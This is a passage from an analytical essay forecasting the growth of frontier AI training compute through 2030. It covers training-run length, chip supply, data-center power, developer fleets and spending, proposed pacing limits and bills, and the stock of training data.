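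Lead times can also shrink. xAI built its Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, while a project of that size usually takes one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have the funding. And if researchers learn to predict what a larger model will earn, perhaps from better benchmarks, investors won't need to wait for each model to reach customers before paying for the next cluster. To some extent they have already stopped waiting. Epoch AI judged in *AI in 2030* that the spending plans of AI developers and chipmakers were consistent with growth on trend until at least 2028.

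Growth in OpenAI's compute showed no sign of slowing by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because much of the capacity that opened in 2025 came from projects small enough to have short lead times. Lead times should slow growth more for the projects of 2027 and 2028.

Lead times slow the growth of a developer's total compute before they slow the growth of its largest training run, because the developer can give that run a larger share of the total. Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing at 5x a year for another one or two years.

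### Why runs stop getting longer

Developers have also trained larger models by running their chips for longer. Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4x a year (90% confidence interval 1.3x to 1.5x) in a sample of 38 leading language models released since 2020. This cannot go on for long, because the longer a run takes, the more it risks being overtaken by one that starts later.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a simple model. A developer has a fixed budget and wants to finish by a certain date. The compute it will have by then is the speed of the chips it can afford on the day it starts, multiplied by the time left. If it waits a little, the chips get faster but the time gets shorter. When plenty of time is left, a small improvement in speed applies to a long run and waiting pays. When little time is left, waiting costs more than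 it gains. The best length is where the two effects cancel:

best length in years = 1 ÷ g

Here g is the annual rate of improvement, expressed as a natural logarithm. Sevilla and colleagues put g at 0.28 for chips, which gives a best run length of 3.6 years. Better algorithms are a further reason to wait, since they get more out of every FLOP. The paper uses an older estimate that algorithms had become 44 times as efficient in seven years, which adds 0.54 to g and shortens the best run to 1.2 years.

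Algorithms for language models have improved faster than that. Epoch AI later used growth rates of 3x a year for algorithms and 1.35x a year for the computing power a dollar buys. The natural logarithms of these rates, 1.10 and 0.30, add up to a g of 1.40, which makes the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If runs keep getting longer at the same rate, they will reach that length around May 2027. The 90% range is 6 to 14 months for the best length and August 2025 to September 2029 for the date.

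Nine months is a soft limit, because the benefits of a longer run fade well before then. In the simple model, a four-month run that ends on the same day as the ideal run still gets about 80% as much effective compute, and a two-month run gets half. The developer can use its chips for something else before the shorter run starts. In an Epoch AI podcast, Edelman also favored shorter runs because a model needs a good deal of work after pretraining before it is ready for customers, and thought three to six months was reasonable. Developers may have settled on even less, since Epoch AI cites recent reports that frontier runs have stabilized at around two months.

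Commenters on *The longest training run* objected that a developer can save the model partway through a run and continue on better hardware. Some thought a run could also pick up better algorithms. Sevilla and colleagues had already considered new hardware. If a developer can add chips during a run, its growing budget is no longer a reason to delay the start, because the new money can go into the existing run. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case that combines adding chips with improving algorithms, and got a best length of 10.2 months. Their calculation assumes that the training method is more or less fixed at the start. If developers can also change the method partway through, the limit would be looser, but they would still have the commercial reasons to finish quickly.

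In the podcast, Edelman told Sevilla that growth would fall from 5x a year to between 2.5x and 3x if training runs stopped getting longer. That estimate seems a little low. If longer runs contribute 1.4x a year, growth of 4x to 5x would fall to between 2.9x and 3.6x without them.

Even at the slower rates, the largest training runs would become much larger than today's. Starting from Grok 4 in mid-2025, training compute would reach 2e29 FLOP at the very end of 2030 if it grew 3x a year, or in early 2032 if it grew 2.5x a year. Growth of 2.6x a year would be enough to reach 1e29 FLOP by the end of 2030, which fits with Sevilla and Edelman's expectation that the largest run would reach that size by the end of the decade even with a slowdown.

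Using more chips at once can make up for shorter runs, and developers have some spare chips to start with. Edelman noted that xAI trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips, although its cluster had between 100,000 and 200,000. But using a whole cluster gives only a one-time gain, and after that developers have to get more chips from the rest of the world's supply.

### One run's share of the world's chips

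A frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute in 2025, so runs could grow faster than the total for some time, but not indefinitely. The threshold used here is one third of the total, which is towards the upper end of the range that Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* allowed for any one company.

The largest run's share of the world's AI compute would have to grow 13.3-fold to rise from 2.5% to a third. If runs stay the same length and their compute grows 4x a year while world capacity grows 2.3x, that share grows 1.74x a year and reaches a third in 4.7 years. If runs instead get 1.4x longer each year, the number of chips they use only has to grow 2.9x a year, so the share rises much more slowly. The table shows when the largest run would need a third of the world's AI compute, counting from September 2025. It also covers world capacity growing 3x a year,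 as it did in 2025.

| Growth of the largest run | Growth of world capacity | If runs stay the same length | If runs lengthen 1.4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 2.3x a year | Mid-2030 | 2037 |
| 5x a year | 2.3x a year | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| 4x a year | 3x a year | 2034 | Never |
| 5x a year | 3x a year | Late 2030 | 2040 |

The last column is mostly hypothetical. A two-month run that lengthened 1.4x a year would take more than a year by mid-2031, much longer than makes economic sense. If runs get longer only until May 2027, the dates in the first two rows move to the first half of 2031 and late 2029, a delay of about a year at most.

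The more important assumption is how fast world capacity grows. If it grows 2.3x a year, a single run would use a third of the world's AI compute around the end of the decade, and after that training could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. But in the first row's scenario, the largest run would already be about 650 times its 2025 size by mid-2030, most of the thousandfold increase that Epoch AI forecast in *AI in 2030*. If capacity keeps tripling each year, training would not reach the one-third limit this decade unless it grows 5x a year.

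A developer would also have to own or rent that third. Epoch AI estimated that, in 2025, OpenAI's computing power was growing 4x a year and the world's 3x. If those rates continued, OpenAI's share of 10% to 15% would reach a third in the first half of 2029. OpenAI would then have to stop serving customers to put all of its computing power into one run. It is hard to imagine OpenAI doing this for more than a few weeks, so the practical limit for one run is probably less than a third of the world's computing power.

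### A projection from chips and power

Extrapolated growth rates ignore which chips developers will have and what else they need them for. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, made a projection in 2026 that takes both into account. For each year Nesov estimated how much power a leading developer would have, how much of it could go to pretraining, and which generation of chips would be available. The projection assumes three-month runs in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. For a model of 2026, trained on 200,000 H100s, the calculation is

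200,000 chips × 2e15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.9e6 seconds ≈ 1.3e27 FLOP

For later years the chips are Nvidia's newer generations, named Blackwell, Rubin and Feynman.

| Year of the model | Developer's total power at the end of the year before | Power used for pretraining | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 to 2 GW | 0.3 GW | 1.3e27 | 65 |
| 2027 | 3 to 4 GW | 1 GW | 6e27 | 300 |
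| 2028 | 10 GW | 3 GW | 2e28 | 1,000 |
| 2029 | 17 GW | 5 GW | 8e28 | 4,000 |
| 2030 | 28 GW | 7 GW | 1e29 | 5,000 |
| 2031 | 40 GW | 11 GW | 2.2e29 | 11,000 |

Growth stays close to 4x a year until 2029 and then falls to about 1.7x a year, partly because the developer's total power grows more slowly after 2027. Nesov based the power figures after 2027 on estimates of global AI compute from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. The developer also needs its newest machines to serve its largest models, so it trains on the previous generation. The 2030 model would be trained on Rubin chips even though the developer would already have Feynman chips.

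This slowdown would delay a 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4 by only about a year, from 2030 to 2031. The projected run for 2030 uses 1e29 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's forecast in *AI in 2030* and is half of what a 10,000-fold increase requires. Most of the shortfall comes from assuming that the run lasts three months. Training for six months on the same chips would reach 2e29 FLOP in 2030. The projection also leaves out reinforcement learning. If developers come to spend as much compute on that as on pretraining, the total for 2030 would double again.

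The later rows are the least reliable. Nesov had to guess the speed and power draw of Feynman chips, which Nvidia had not yet released, and the jump to 10 GW by the end of 2027 relies on outside estimates of what Anthropic and OpenAI will have. A one-year delay in that expansion would push the whole schedule back by about as much. (Nesov also expects these runs to be short of new training data, but that affects how good the models would be more than how much compute they could use.)

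### Deliberate limits

All of these estimates assume that developers want to train larger models as soon as they can. By late 2026, some developers had begun to argue for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says he thinks the industry needs to slow down enough to manage the risks, and proposes laws to make it do so. He calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states could then build powerful AI first.

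Anthropic had already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the files that contain its parameters). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage of Amodei's essay that explains the delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he says that no security or safety incident prompted the delay.

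A six-week delay has very little effect on the growth of training compute. It postpones one run at one company, Anthropic, which can keep acquiring chips in the meantime, so the run may even be larger when it starts.

The effect on what AI can do is probably even smaller. A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since research continues throughout (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

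Amodei's proposed waiting period would probably do more. For 60 to 90 days after training a significantly better model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of later models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a similar result for superintelligence, but it also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it isn't independent confirmation. A waiting period would still let a company train each model with as much compute as it liked.

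Other proposals would limit training more directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree not to go beyond certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, so a limit on how low it can go would stop developers from using more compute to reduce the loss further. It would not set a fixed limit on FLOP, because a company with better algorithms would reach the same perplexity with less compute. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but prefers other measures, because developers could game this one. The paper points out that a model that never used the letter "Z" would predict text worse but could still be extremely capable.

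As one alternative, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that developers spend no more than 15% of their compute on research to make models more capable, with auditors checking the figures. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay by about a year the point at which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

A large training run might still fit under a cap like that. In Nesov's projection, the 2031 run uses 11 of the developer's 40 GW for three months, which is about 7% of its compute for the year. If the cap applied to yearly totals and included training runs, the run would use about half the allowance, leaving the rest for all other capabilities research. The developer would have to give up a lot of experiments, and might decide that a smaller run was a better use of its allowance.

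All of these are voluntary or only proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI before the US Congress in early December 2026. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal AI office called CAISI require companies to stay within limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to developing frontier models. Training compute is the most obvious such input, and it is easier to measure than capabilities. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both would let the government block dangerous models, but neither deals directly with the pace of development.

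If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act and CAISI set a low limit, no American company could legally train a model with 2e29 FLOP in 2030, however many chips it had. The draft is far from becoming law and has one Republican backer. If it did pass, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later, which means July 2028 even if the bill became law in January 2027. In Nesov's projection, the largest models of that year already use about 2e28 FLOP, 1,000 times as much as GPT-4.

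## How far training runs and their hardware have grown by late 2026

### The largest runs since GPT-4

Developers no longer publish the training compute of their leading models, so checking the forecasts requires outside estimates. For 2025 models, the website *Power & grid demand*, which reproduces Epoch AI's data, gave estimates in June 2026 of about 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4, 4e26 for GPT-4.5, 3e26 for Grok 3 and 6e25 for GPT-5. Epoch AI's older list of models above 1e25 FLOP had GPT-4.5 at only 6.4e25, a sixth as much. The higher figure seems more believable, because Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) guesses that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4.

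Much less is known about 2026. The website's eight largest runs include no 2026 flagship from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI. The best figure for that year is still Nesov's guess of 1.3e27 FLOP, based on 200,000 H100s running for three months. Nesov thinks Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 probably used about that much, and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5 too. Anthropic charges twice as much per input token for Mythos 5 as for its earlier Opus 4.6, which fits with a larger model but doesn't prove it. Elon Musk has said that xAI is training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, but their training compute can't be calculated without the number of tokens and the fraction of the parameters that handles each one. There is no useful public figure for Google's 2026 models.

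The hardware for a run of 1.3e27 FLOP existed by the start of 2026. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that training GPT-4 took. At 2e25 FLOP per run, 70 runs add up to 1.4e27 FLOP. Anthropic was using a larger site in New Carlisle, Indiana.

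The last two columns below show the compute expected at each model's release date if compute grew 4x a year. The first column starts from GPT-4 in March 2023 and the second from Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Status | 4x line from GPT-4 | 4x line from Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3e26 to 5e26 | Estimated | 2.9e26 | 8e25 |
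| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 4e26 | Estimated | 3.0e26 | 9e25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | Estimated | 5.0e26 | 1.4e26 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6e25 | Estimated | 5.6e26 | 1.6e26 |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Up to 1.3e27 | Guessed | 1.5e27 | 4e26 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 1.3e27 | Guessed | 1.8e27 | 5e26 |
| Google and xAI models of 2026 | 2026 | Unknown | No estimate | – | – |

Grok 4's training compute was almost exactly on the trend line that starts from GPT-4. Mythos 5 was about three months behind that line, if the guess at its compute is right. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast started from Llama 3.1 405B instead, and every model with a compute figure except GPT-5 is well above that forecast's line.

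Each month without a larger known run lowers the frontier relative to the growth trends. By early December 2026, the trend from GPT-4 had reached 3.5e27 FLOP, and the trend from Llama 3.1, which underlies the 2030 forecast, had reached 1.0e27. A frontier of 1.3e27 would be about a third of the GPT-4 trend and slightly above the Llama 3.1 trend. If Grok 4 were still the largest run, the frontier would be below both. That seems unlikely, because much more hardware has opened since and developers have released newer models whose compute nobody outside the companies has estimated. The frontier is probably close to the path that Epoch AI projected in 2024, but estimates better than guesses exist only for Grok 4 and earlier models.

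Over the four years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, training compute would have to grow about 3.5x a year to reach 2e29 FLOP from Mythos 5's 1.3e27, or about 4.5x a year from Grok 4's 5e26. The task looks easier when counted from each model's release date, which gives about 3x a year for both. Reaching 1e29 FLOP, the endpoint in *AI in 2030*, would take about 3x or 3.8x a year from the end of 2026.

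Another forecast appears to have been too high. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Even its conservative scenario, in which investment stalls after the clusters then under construction, gave about 10 by 2027. *Power & grid demand* shows only three in June 2026 (Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4). Secrecy explains an unknown part of the gap, because models without compute estimates are not counted. But GPT-5 is missing because OpenAI chose to train it with less compute.

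### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and all other training after pretraining. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more compute in post-training to teach models to reason through problems. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies with the test.

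Instead of training GPT-5 with less compute, OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to GPT-4.5 and had a larger and presumably better model. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Post-training a large model takes more experiments, and each one is slower and more expensive because the model has to generate long attempts at every task. Post-training also needs good tasks, which people have to design. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released it in August 2025. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, although Epoch AI is unsure how much that affected the decision.

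OpenAI was short of chips as well. Josh You of Epoch AI told the news site Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says such a run would occupy around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Josh You called that "pretty irresponsible" when the company also had to serve customers and run experiments.

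Both reasons were temporary. Post-training compute was growing as fast as tenfold every four months, according to one estimate that Epoch AI cites. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and any further increase would then take as much compute as a larger pretraining run. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. Chips also became less scarce. By the end of 2025, 200,000 H100s amounted to about 11% of OpenAI's computing power and 17% of Anthropic's, so either company could spare that many for three months and still serve its customers.

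Nesov's third reason concerns running the model after training. The eight chips in an H100 server share 640 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for a model with several trillion parameters. A rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips has about 14 terabytes. Developers had little reason to train a huge model in 2024 because they would have had to run it slowly across many servers. They had more reason once these racks became common in 2026.

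Josh You expected no pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. If Nesov is right about Mythos 5, such a run happened at least half a year earlier than You forecast.

### Sales of computing power

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull while buyers wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips, none of which appeared in Nvidia's sales figures up to July 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports, however, that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents.

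The 2024 study's assumptions about the number and speed of chips imply that computing power grows 1.9x to 2.9x a year, and the growth in actual sales is in the upper half of that range.

If chip sales grow 2.5x in 2026, the 2030 target of a six-month run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 7% to 9% of the world's AI computing capacity, even if spending on chips then stopped growing. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025. That total had tripled during the year, so 2025 sales were about 13 million, and growth of 2.5x would add 33 million in 2026. If spending then stayed flat and chips kept getting about 30% better value each year, the historical rate that Epoch AI uses, sales would be about 43 million in 2027, 56 million in 2028 and 73 million in 2029. Ignoring chips that wear out, the world would then have about 225 million H100-equivalents, and the run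 would need 16 million to 21 million of them.

That is a larger share than the 2.5% that frontier runs used in 2025, but far below the 26% in the 2024 study. If sales instead kept growing 2.5x a year until 2029, the run would need only about 2% of the total. But annual spending on AI chips and data centers would then have to reach about $7 trillion in 2029, up from about $1 trillion in 2026, so the lower projection is safer to rely on. Even under that projection, the world will have enough chips, but it is less certain that one developer will get enough of them and use them in a single run.

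### The largest data centers

Single sites have grown faster than sales. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, using a dataset of 500 machines, that the computing performance of AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, while their cost and power needs doubled every year. The leader in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and $7 billion worth of hardware and needed 300 MW of power. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 470,000 in December 2025. Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 to raise the record to 1.1 million in July 2026.

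Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still listed Colossus 2 as the largest site by computing capacity in November. Its capacity seems to be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, since a Huawei site with 81,000 had 7% as much. That is somewhat below the 1.4 million that Epoch AI had forecast a year earlier for 2026. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was close behind. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that Abilene's capacity doubled from 509,000 to 1,019,000 H100-equivalents between late October and November 1, at a total cost of $31 billion.

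With 1.1 million H100-equivalents, 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, a developer could do 7e27 FLOP in three months at one site. That is five times the guess for Mythos 5, and twice what a training run would use in December 2026 if compute had grown fourfold a year since GPT-4. So the sites are not currently limiting training runs.

If the largest site's computing capacity kept doubling every seven months, one site would have the 16 million H100-equivalents needed for a 2e29 FLOP run by late 2028. But the sites companies have planned are growing more slowly. The largest that Epoch AI projected in mid-2026 was Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, when the trend would require 6.5 million. At the planned pace, doubling about every ten months, a site would reach 16 million in late 2029, and a six-month run could still finish in 2030. Plans can shrink, however.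 In October 2026 Epoch AI cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million. But companies can also turn empty land into a working data center in under two years, so some of the largest sites of 2029 are probably missing from current projections.

By power, the largest site in November 2026 was New Carlisle. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at 1,037 MW for the computing hardware alone, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and Abilene at 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. New Carlisle has the most power but less computing capacity than either of the others, because Amazon filled it with its own Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newest ones. (About four in five of these power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.)

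| Quantity | Assumed in 2024 | Estimated by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power sold | 1.9x to 2.9x a year | 2.5x a year |
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW in 2030 | About 1.2 GW with cooling |
| Power for one run over many sites | 2 to 45 GW in 2030 | OpenAI's whole fleet: 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 |
| Chips for one run, in H100-equivalents | 20 to 400 million in 2030 | OpenAI's whole fleet: 1.7 million at the end of 2025 |

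Campus power has therefore reached the bottom of the forecast range about four years early. A 2e29 run at one site would need 6 GW, which is still far away. The power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a 6 GW site would be running around the end of 2028, but the largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, will have only 2.3 GW for its hardware when it is complete in 2028. Unless developers announce much larger campuses soon, a 2e29 run will have to use several linked sites. National supply looks better than it did in 2024, when Epoch AI assumed that 30 GW would be left for AI in the United States in 2030. The later forecast by EPRI and Epoch AI, reported by Modern Power Systems, is more than 50 GW, up from about 5 GW in 2025.

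### What OpenAI and Anthropic have

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed the power of its whole fleet over several years. It reported having 0.2 GW at the end of 2023. A year later that had tripled to 0.6 GW, and by the end of 2025 it had tripled again, to 1.9 GW. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the last figure into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling as the fleet grew. As a check, it estimates the fleet from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 and the going hourly price of a chip. The result, 1.64 million, is close enough to make the power figure credible.

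The estimate for Anthropic is weaker, because it starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that its rival had 1.4 GW. Epoch AI gives these figures for the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
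| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

xAI was last, although it had done the largest known training run. It made up for its smaller fleet by putting more of it into one model. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, for up to $15 billion a year. Deals like that one increase a developer's compute without adding anything to the world's.

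Outside analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, and OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for itself in 2027. Nesov's figure of 3 to 4 GW for 2026 is lower because it leaves out chips that cloud companies use to sell access to the developers' models. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected a training run of 2e29 FLOP in 2030 to need 6 GW. If OpenAI reaches 12 GW in 2027, its fleet will draw twice that much power.

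Spending has followed a similar path. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Its filing for a stock market listing shows $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and Epoch AI puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. Epoch AI calculates that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Some of the latest increase reflects higher prices, since hourly chip rental prices rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May.

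Customers have paid for much of this, but not all. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half of the year. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company still swung back to an operating loss as its growth slowed. The cloud companies that own most of the chips also have less room to increase spending. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow to cover the difference, but not indefinitely.

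### Why a larger fleet need not mean a larger run

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's computing fleet was 17 times as large as it had been two years earlier. It could have repeated all of Grok 4's training in about four days, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship release that year, used only about three times as much training compute as GPT-4.

Most of the new capacity went to uses other than final training runs. OpenAI's cloud bill in 2024 was $6.8 billion, of which Epoch AI attributes about $5 billion to research and development and only $500 million to final training runs. In 2025 the bill was $16.3 billion, and projected research compute was about $9 billion. The remainder, mostly the cost of serving users, rose about fourfold, from under $2 billion to over $7 billion, while research compute less than doubled. The accounts behind these numbers may not match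 exactly. Anthropic still spent most of its compute budget on research and training in 2025.

Denain and Wu point out that final runs get a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments while researchers fix bugs or wait for the next test. Reinforcement learning is also inefficient. Denain and Wu assume it achieves at most 20% utilization, compared with up to 35% for pretraining on the same chips. As developers move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the same hardware performs fewer FLOP.

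The developers' own staff now also compete for the chips. OpenAI's researchers use AI agents to write code and run experiments, and Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of this use, at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. New hardware particularly benefits this kind of work. In the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x, while its raw 8-bit computing power, which matters more for pretraining, grew 2.6x.

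How fast the largest run can grow therefore depends on both the size of the fleet and the share of it a developer is willing to commit. If Nesov's guess about Mythos 5 is right, Anthropic used about 17% of its fleet for three months. A six-month run of 2e29 FLOP would need 16 million H100-equivalents. At the same share, that would take a fleet of about 94 million, 79 times what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic's fleet would reach that size in early 2029 if it grew 4x a year, or at the end of 2029 if it grew 3x a year, and in either case the run could finish in 2030. At 2.5x a year, the growth rate of world chip sales, the run could not start until autumn 2030 and would end in 2031. To finish sooner, Anthropic would have to give the run a larger share of its chips.

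## Whether there is enough to train on

At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2e29 FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens. The largest datasets that developers were known to have used by 2024 held about 15 trillion. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web, with duplicates removed, contained around 500 trillion tokens of text and would grow 50% by 2030. The resulting 750 trillion tokens would be enough for a run of 1.7e29 FLOP, slightly short of 2e29.

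Much web text is junk, and filtering it out makes the gap much larger. FineWeb, a public dataset, contains only about 15% of the text collected for it. A developer who kept the same share of the web in 2030 would have about 110 trillion tokens. The compute that a dataset can support grows with the square of its size, so these tokens would support only about 4e27 FLOP, which is a fiftieth of the target and about three times Nesov's guess for the training compute of Claude Mythos 5.

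The 500 trillion figure is uncertain. Epoch AI thought the true figure could be as low as 100 trillion, counting only collections already compiled, or as high as 3,000 trillion, including private data. Because training compute grows with the square of the data, that thirtyfold range in data means a 900-fold range in compute.

### From 500 trillion tokens to 20 quadrillion

Epoch AI estimated that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens would be available for training in 2030, counting images and video as well as web text. The internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, these come to about 440 trillion tokens. Public audio would add 50 to 100 trillion at most.

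Epoch AI illustrated the top of the range with a generous value for every input. It took 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, then assumed that the stock doubles by 2030, that filtering removes 80% of it, and that developers train on the rest ten times:

(2 + 4) quadrillion × 2 × 0.2 × 10 = 24 quadrillion

The assumption of ten passes over the data is the weakest part of this estimate. With a single pass, the total is 2.4 quadrillion tokens, and the largest training run it supports is a hundred times smaller, at about 2e30 FLOP. That is still well above the target, but it depends on high values for all the other assumptions.

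The rate for converting images into text-equivalent tokens is also uncertain. Chameleon-34B, a model of the time, used 1,024 tokens per image, while the most compact encoders needed 32, which Epoch AI adjusted to 22 to make the count comparable with text tokens. These rates help estimate how much data a model can process, but not how much it learns about law or programming from a trillion tokens of video. Epoch AI noted that research on this kind of transfer was scarce. It said images and video might each contribute as much as text, which would allow runs ten times larger. But in its central estimates, images and video together come to slightly less than the text, and adding them makes the largest run about 3.5 times larger.

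Copyright law could shrink the stock of training data, but probably not by much. Epoch AI expected it to affect quality more than quantity, since the owners who can afford to sue tend to publish the best material, such as books and newspapers. Some of them sell licenses instead of suing. OpenAI has made deals with The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media, among others.

### Training on the same text again

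Developers who run short of fresh text can reuse what they have. Each pass through a dataset is called an epoch (the research group has nothing to do with it). In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for what the extra passes are worth, which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, restate:

effective tokens = U × (1 + K × (1 − e^(−R ÷ K)))

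U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and K a constant fitted to experiments. The first repeat is worth almost as much as new text, and each later one is worth less. If K were 15, for example, four passes would be worth 3.7 passes over new text, ten would be worth 7.8, and no number of passes would be worth more than 16.

In this formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful. In practice it does become harmful, because a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorize it and gets worse at predicting anything else. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of small models for up to 16 passes and found that they could describe the damage by adding a penalty to the predicted loss. In its simplest form the penalty is

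P × R × N ÷ U

where N is the number of parameters and P another fitted constant. The penalty is larger for large models and small datasets. In the versions that fit best, it also rises faster than the number of repeats, so each extra pass does more damage than the one before.

The researchers then compared the formulas for a developer with 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2e19 FLOP. The ordinary scaling law gave an optimal model size of 700 million parameters, trained for ten passes over the data. The 2023 formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the new one gave 2.2 billion and three. The researchers trained all three models, and the largest predicted text best, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3 and 20.4 for the others. Strong weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters from growing large, cut the penalty by about 70%.

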